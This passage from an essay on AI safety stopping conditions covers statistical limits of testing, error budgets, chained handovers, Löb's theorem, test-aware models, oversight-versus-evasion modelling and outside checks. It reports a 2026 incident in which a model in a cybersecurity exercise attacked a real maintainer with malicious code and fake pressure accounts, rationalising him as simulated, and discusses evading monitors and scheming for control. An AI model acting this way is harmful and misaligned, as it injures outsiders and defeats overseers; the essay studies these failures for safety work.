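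MacAskill opposes pausing training now because he expects less careful developers would catch up and chips would accumulate. If the pause came when AIs were at about human level, they could help with the research and the danger would be more obvious. He suggests that a panel of prominent researchers, including some sceptics, declare when AI has begun to accelerate its own development rapidly. Countries would then meet to decide what to do. This plan specifies what would trigger a pause and who would decide when that point had been reached, but it depends on the panel acting while there is still time to stop.

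A plan to reflect later also shouldn't make people relax about how they reach that point. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, argues that if wise and careful people end up in control, most bad futures will already have been avoided. The greater danger is that something goes wrong before then. A developer who justifies a risky step by saying that later generations can correct any mistakes should therefore have to show that those generations will still be able to correct them after the step is taken.

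## Telling from inside whether the end has been reached

A developer can show that later generations could still correct a mistake only by predicting how its AIs will behave in untested situations. Most stopping conditions depend on a prediction like this. The people making the prediction usually built the AIs and want to move on, and they increasingly rely on other AIs to run the tests and read the results.

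### How much testing a low failure rate takes

Suppose a model does serious harm in a fraction p of its tasks, and the tasks are independent. Its chance of completing n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough tasks to bring that chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n ≈ 3 ÷ p

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that this takes 299 tasks for a rate of 1%. For a rate of one in a million, it takes about three million tasks, or 4.7 million if the model fails once.

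A zero from a small test therefore means little. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), an evaluation method produced no false positives on 20 components, but the true rate could still be as high as 13.9%. Some published zeros are harder to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results from AI developers. OpenAI's results came from repeated runs of a single task, while Anthropic's were counts of challenges, each attempted 30 times. Neither count can simply be used as n in the formula.

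Engineers met this problem decades ago in aircraft software. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies side by side would still take 114 years.

AI developers have an advantage here because they can run a short task millions of times. A large company can afford three million trials at a dollar each. But if each trial is a month-long research project, like the ones Greenblatt proposes before a handoff, three million of them add up to 250,000 years of running time, and someone has to judge the results.

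Butler and Finelli found one favourable case, a system that acts rarely but is quick to test. If software handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing is enough. The decision whether to build a more capable successor is also rare, but nobody can simulate it and its consequences in a tenth of a second.

The faults that show up most often get fixed first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the system less. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, give figures for a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and fixes, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130, the ratio was 70.

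A fix can also introduce a fault worse than the old one. They argue that the only way to be confident it hasn't is to run the repaired system for a long time without a failure. Retraining a model is a fix in this sense, so three million failure-free trials of last month's model don't automatically count as evidence about this month's model.

They also work out what a clean record proves to someone who starts out knowing nothing. After t₀ years without a failure, the chance of another t years without one is:

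t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A hold that has gone well for one year would have a 1 in 2 chance of going well for another year, and a 1 in 11 chance of going well for ten more. People know something about their AIs, so the real odds may be better, but the extra confidence has to come from something other than the record. Littlewood and Strigini find that combining several kinds of evidence, such as a good test record and a good design process, helps only modestly.

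Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either accept reliability low enough to measure or give up on measuring it. The first option is reasonable for AI whose failures are small and reversible. A developer could show that a model rarely corrupts files and keep backups for when it does. But testing can't confirm that a yearly existential risk is as low as 10^−15, and no backup would allow recovery from an existential catastrophe.

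### Testing until something passes

If a test wrongly passes 5% of bad systems, a developer who tries ten bad systems in turn has a good chance of getting one through:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) simulated this with 100 candidates, all harmful. When any candidate that passed a test at the 5% level could go into use, a harmful one went into use 97.5% of the time. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

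The 5% is the share of bad systems that pass, not the chance that a system which passed is bad. That chance also depends on how many candidates were safe to begin with, which may be very few if alignment is very hard. Suppose one in 100 is safe, and the test passes every safe one and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, 100 safe ones and 495 bad ones pass, so even though the test is good, 83% of the systems it approves are bad.

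Medical researchers want to stop a trial early if a drug clearly works, but each look at the data is another chance to be fooled by luck. With five evenly spaced looks at the 5% level, a useless drug appears to work about 14% of the time. The standard solution is to set a stopping boundary in advance. Stuart Pocock's 1977 boundary requires significance at about the 1.6% level at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's 1979 boundary requires about 0.0005% at the first look and about 4% at the last. Both keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5%.

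A clinical trial checks the results for one drug a planned number of times, but an AI developer changes the model between tests and doesn't know how many attempts it will need. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) shows that checking repeatedly until something passes is unsafe even if each check is sound, and proposes measures of evidence that stay valid no matter when testing stops. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) limits the total chance of error over a system's whole life. In its example, the chance of ever deploying a bad version stays below 0.5%, however many updates there are.

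A simple version of such a budget allows the first attempt a 2.5% error rate and each later attempt half the rate of the one before, so the total can never exceed 5%. By the tenth attempt, the test may pass only 0.005% of bad systems, but it needs less than three times as many tasks as the first. To rule out a failure rate of 1%, the first attempt needs 368 tasks without a failure and the tenth needs 988.

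The budget only accounts for luck. Repeated audits also select for models that evade them, as Bowman concedes, and no correction for the number of attempts fixes that. Developers need new tests each time, and good ideas for tests are limited. Someone also has to count the attempts, including those a company abandoned. If ten companies each use up a 5% budget independently, there is again a 40% chance that at least one deploys a bad system.

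### Errors that pass from one generation to the next

Even if the test for each generation is sound, the remaining risk accumulates over the whole chain. If each of 20 handovers to a new generation is 99% reliable, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.99^20, or about 82%. To raise that chance to 95%, each handover must be about 99.7% reliable.

A record of past successes can't establish reliability that high. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has worked n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, its chance of working next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After 19 successful handovers, this chance is 95%. It reaches 99% only after 98, and the process would probably be over by then.

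The 82% assumes that failures are independent. If they have a common cause, the result changes a great deal, although the average failure rate in each row below is 1%:

| How handovers fail | Chance that all 20 succeed |
|---|---|
| Independently | 82% |
| A 5% chance that the method is flawed, in which case each handover fails 20% of the time | 95% |
| A 1% chance of a shared flaw that ruins every handover | 99% |

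Correlation between failures makes a chain safer because the failures are concentrated in fewer possible worlds. But it makes the chain less safe when each generation is supposed to catch the previous one's mistakes. Suppose each handover has a 1% chance of introducing a serious flaw that does no damage until the end, and each new generation has a 50% chance of finding and removing an inherited flaw. The AIs at the end of the chain are then free of such flaws about 98% of the time. If all the generations share a blind spot that hides the flaw, none of them removes it, and the figure falls back to 82%.

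This is a reason to have each generation's work checked by something unlike its predecessor. It also means a project can't estimate its risk by multiplying 99% by itself 20 times, unless it knows where the 1% comes from.

### What a system can prove about its successor

Some researchers have hoped that AIs could avoid these problems by proving each successor safe before switching it on. A 1955 theorem by the logician Martin Löb limits one way of doing this.

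Let T be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, that is strong enough to do arithmetic and describe its own proofs. Löb's theorem states that if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P. So unless T can already prove P, it cannot prove that its own proofs of P would be correct.

The argument uses a sentence S, which means "if T proves S, then P":

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P".
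2. If T proves S, it also proves that it proves S. Putting these together, it proves P.
3. By the first step, P then follows. T has now shown that if T proves S, then P.
4. That is exactly what S means, so T has proved S.
5. T can verify that it has proved S, and P follows.

Now let P be "0 = 1". If T could prove that everything it proves is true, it would prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove that its own proofs are always right.

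Suppose an AI acts only when T proves that the action is safe, and it wants to build a smarter AI that follows the same rule. It can't work through all the successor's future actions, because it would have to be as smart as the successor to do so. It therefore needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe is in fact safe. By Löb's theorem, T can't provide that guarantee. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

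The AI could give its successor a weaker system that T can show to be reliable. Each later successor would then need an even weaker system. A process with 20 generations could start with a system strong enough to allow for 20 successively weaker ones, but a process with no planned end would eventually run out of weaker systems to use.

The theorem leaves other options open. T can still prove particular facts about a particular successor, such as that its program never opens a network connection. A judge who accepts stronger axioms can vouch for T, although someone then has to trust the judge. An AI could also settle for high confidence instead of proof. *Logical Induction* (Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and learns to trust its own later estimates.

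The obstacle also has little bearing on current models, which don't choose actions by proving them safe. Human mathematicians can't prove their own reasoning consistent either, but they can still do mathematics. Even a complete solution would show only that the successor reasons correctly from its definition of "safe". Whether that definition is right is a separate and probably harder problem.

### Models that recognise a test

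Tests of behaviour assume that a model acts in the test as it would elsewhere. Some of the best recent evidence on this comes from an accident in July 2026, when AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise and left real internet access on. The model's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, it described the maintainer as a "persona" who was part of the exercise.

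In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack for AISI without internet access. They gave the model a summary of its earlier work and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person. They then let it continue while another AI simulated the results of its actions. Separately, they asked it about the situation.

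With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would do harm and was out of scope, yet it still attacked in every run with all 16. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question, since only three models clearly showed a gap between their answers and their actions when asked whether the maintainer was real.

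A model can answer a direct question correctly and then act against that answer during a long task, which weakens any plan to ask the AIs whether a stopping condition has been met.

An AI's reasoning can also favour the answer that lets it finish. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid reason that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 cited a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant in 90% of its answers, although many human programmers use one too. Every invalid reason they found pointed towards a simulation, which would have made the attack acceptable, and they call this a form of motivated reasoning. The study covers only cybersecurity exercises, but an AI assigned to complete the safety work could make the same kind of mistake when judging whether that work is complete.

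To find out how common such attacks are, the team then put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
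| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The two models scored zero for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it ran into obstacles, so a more capable model with the same attitude might have gone ahead. Opus 5.5 mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. Its zero in 300 runs would rule out a rate above 1% if the runs were independent and it behaved the same way outside tests.

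Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so far more often. The researchers therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better aligned or better at noticing tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation.

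Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fake, so it might be more careful on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend counting bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment when a model believes it is in a simulation, because that belief is often wrong. This protects against excusing a dangerous model but doesn't help with one that behaves well because it suspects a test.

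A more direct remedy is to make tests more realistic. Souly et al. (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built a setting that none of the models they tried could reliably distinguish from real use, though future models may be able to. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* points out that it is much harder to find out whether a model will misbehave than whether it can. A scheming model might wait for a chance to seize lasting control. Testers couldn't safely offer it a real chance, and a fake one would have to fool a model smarter than the testers.

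### The race between oversight and evasion

Test results also go out of date, because the models that people oversee keep improving, as do the models that help with oversight. EleutherAI, a research group, has built a mathematical model of this race. It divides the AI labour that builds future AI into a cooperative pool and an uncooperative one, each of which tends to reproduce itself in the next generation. Some cooperative work also produces uncooperative AI by accident. People and cooperative AIs build up a stock of monitoring, m. Uncooperative AIs add to a stock of evasion, e, which also grows as systems get more complex. What people see is:

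observed misbehaviour = true misbehaviour × m ÷ (m + e)

EleutherAI starts with a true rate of 5%, half of which is visible, so the observed rate is 2.5%. If the true rate doubled to 10% but only a quarter of it was visible, observers would still see 2.5%.

Under EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative pool grows to about 25% of AI labour, and the group treats anything above 10% as high risk. When it draws the uncertain inputs at random, 35% of the resulting scenarios end well.

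The observed rate gives some warning. If people check it when AI contributes as much to AI development as humans do, a rate no higher than today's raises the chance of a good outcome from 35% to 60%, and a higher rate lowers it to 29%. A check when AI contributes five times as much as humans is more informative, moving the chances to 79% and 22%. But even then, a rate no higher than today's leaves a 21% chance of a bad outcome. For every good path in the sample, there is a bad one whose observed rate stays within two percentage points of the good path's rate forever.

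In the central case, about three times as much monitoring would keep the uncooperative pool under 10%, and so would fixing known problems six times as fast. Faster fixing alone can't get the pool much below 8%, because people can only fix problems they have seen.

EleutherAI also suggests storing old models and retesting them with each new set of tests. If the new tests keep finding more misbehaviour in an old model, the original audit missed a lot. If they stop finding more in the old model but still find new problems in newer ones, people have probably seen most of the old model's misbehaviour. This measures the hidden part of the equation, but with a delay, so a developer must either wait a long time before building the next generation or get the results too late.

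The forecasts deserve little weight because their most important inputs rest on weak evidence and EleutherAI treats all misbehaviour as if it could pass itself on to later generations. If only a tenth of it can, the uncooperative pool ends up at about 1.5%. The ambiguity is more robust, because people observe the product of two unknown quantities. In this model, nothing special happens when AIs take over most of the work. A single inspection before a handoff would miss problems that build up afterwards.

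### Judges from outside

Outside judges have less reason than a developer to want a passing result, and preparing for them can improve the developer's own checks. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, and that staff discovered the set while assembling material for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

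Outside judges still depend on the developer for access. METR's initial agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks and can be extended by the two parties, and Anthropic's redactions have limited what METR can publish about its work. Outside judges also make mistakes. AISI, for example, left internet access on during a test, which exposed a stranger to an attack.

A fairly simple check caught that attack. UK AISI describes how its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. This check didn't depend on the model's explanation of what it was doing. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, a monitor that read the model's reasoning would probably have let the attack pass, because the reasoning made it sound legitimate.

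### Separately built AIs

A developer could also have its AIs checked by AIs from another company, in the hope that they won't share the same faults. Software engineers tried something similar by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority answer. If three versions fail independently, each on one input in a million, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion.

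Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of one program ran on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everyone, so even teams that never speak to each other tend to make mistakes in the same places.

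Testing can't establish that two versions fail independently when failures are very rare. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, both versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they instead fail together once in 10 million hours, a tester could run them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure.

AI companies train on much of the same text with similar methods, so their models probably share some blind spots. In the AISI study, models from both Anthropic and OpenAI gave invalid reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The study used Claude Opus 5 to run the simulations and classify the answers, so a weakness common to Claude models could have affected both the Claude models being tested and the testing.

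Suppose three AI checkers each miss 10% of dangerous models. If they err independently, all three miss one in 1,000. If half of each checker's misses come from a shared blind spot, all three miss about one in 20, which is 50 times as many. Using three checkers instead of one still cuts the misses from 10% to about 5%. Developers could estimate the overlap by planting faults, though this method has the same limit here as in testing how well AIs correct their successors.

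### Proofs that a machine can check

A judge can accept a machine-checked proof without trusting whoever found it. Even an unreliable AI can write the proof, because a small program can verify each step. A valid proof covers every case that its assumptions allow, so it avoids the problems of sampling and of behaviour under test.

A proof's weak point is its assumptions. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a proof is about a formal description of a system, which may not match the real system. In Anthropic's incidents, the models were supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration error connected them. A correct proof that the sandbox design blocked all outside traffic would have been useless unless it also covered the settings people actually used.

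Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that proofs are also practical only for systems that engineers have designed with proof in mind. Nobody designed large neural networks this way, and nobody has a formal definition of "aligned" that a proof could use. For now, proofs are better suited to the software around a model, such as access controls, tamper-proof logs and the program that counts the votes on whether to resume. AI 2040's condition for superintelligence, an alignment method that provably works, would need both a new kind of AI and an agreed definition of "aligned".

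### Criteria fixed in advance

Writing down the pass mark before the test takes very little effort and prevents people from choosing it to fit the result. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* set its tolerance for false positives at 20% in advance, and the method passed because the upper limit was 13.9%. Readers can see exactly what standard the method met, which is more informative than a claim of "no false positives", even if that would have sounded better.

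A criterion can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. In the same study, a measure based on traffic predicted the results better than the standard measure of a fault's severity, which was based on how much of a component the fault changed. Developers who fix their criteria years before a handoff are likely to find better measures later too, so they need a way to change the criteria. AIs may also learn published criteria in training, which is a reason to publish the pass mark but keep the test questions secret.

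Tightening a criterion late is fairly harmless. But a developer that loosens one after seeing a failure has in effect given the same system another attempt, which should count against the error budget like any other.
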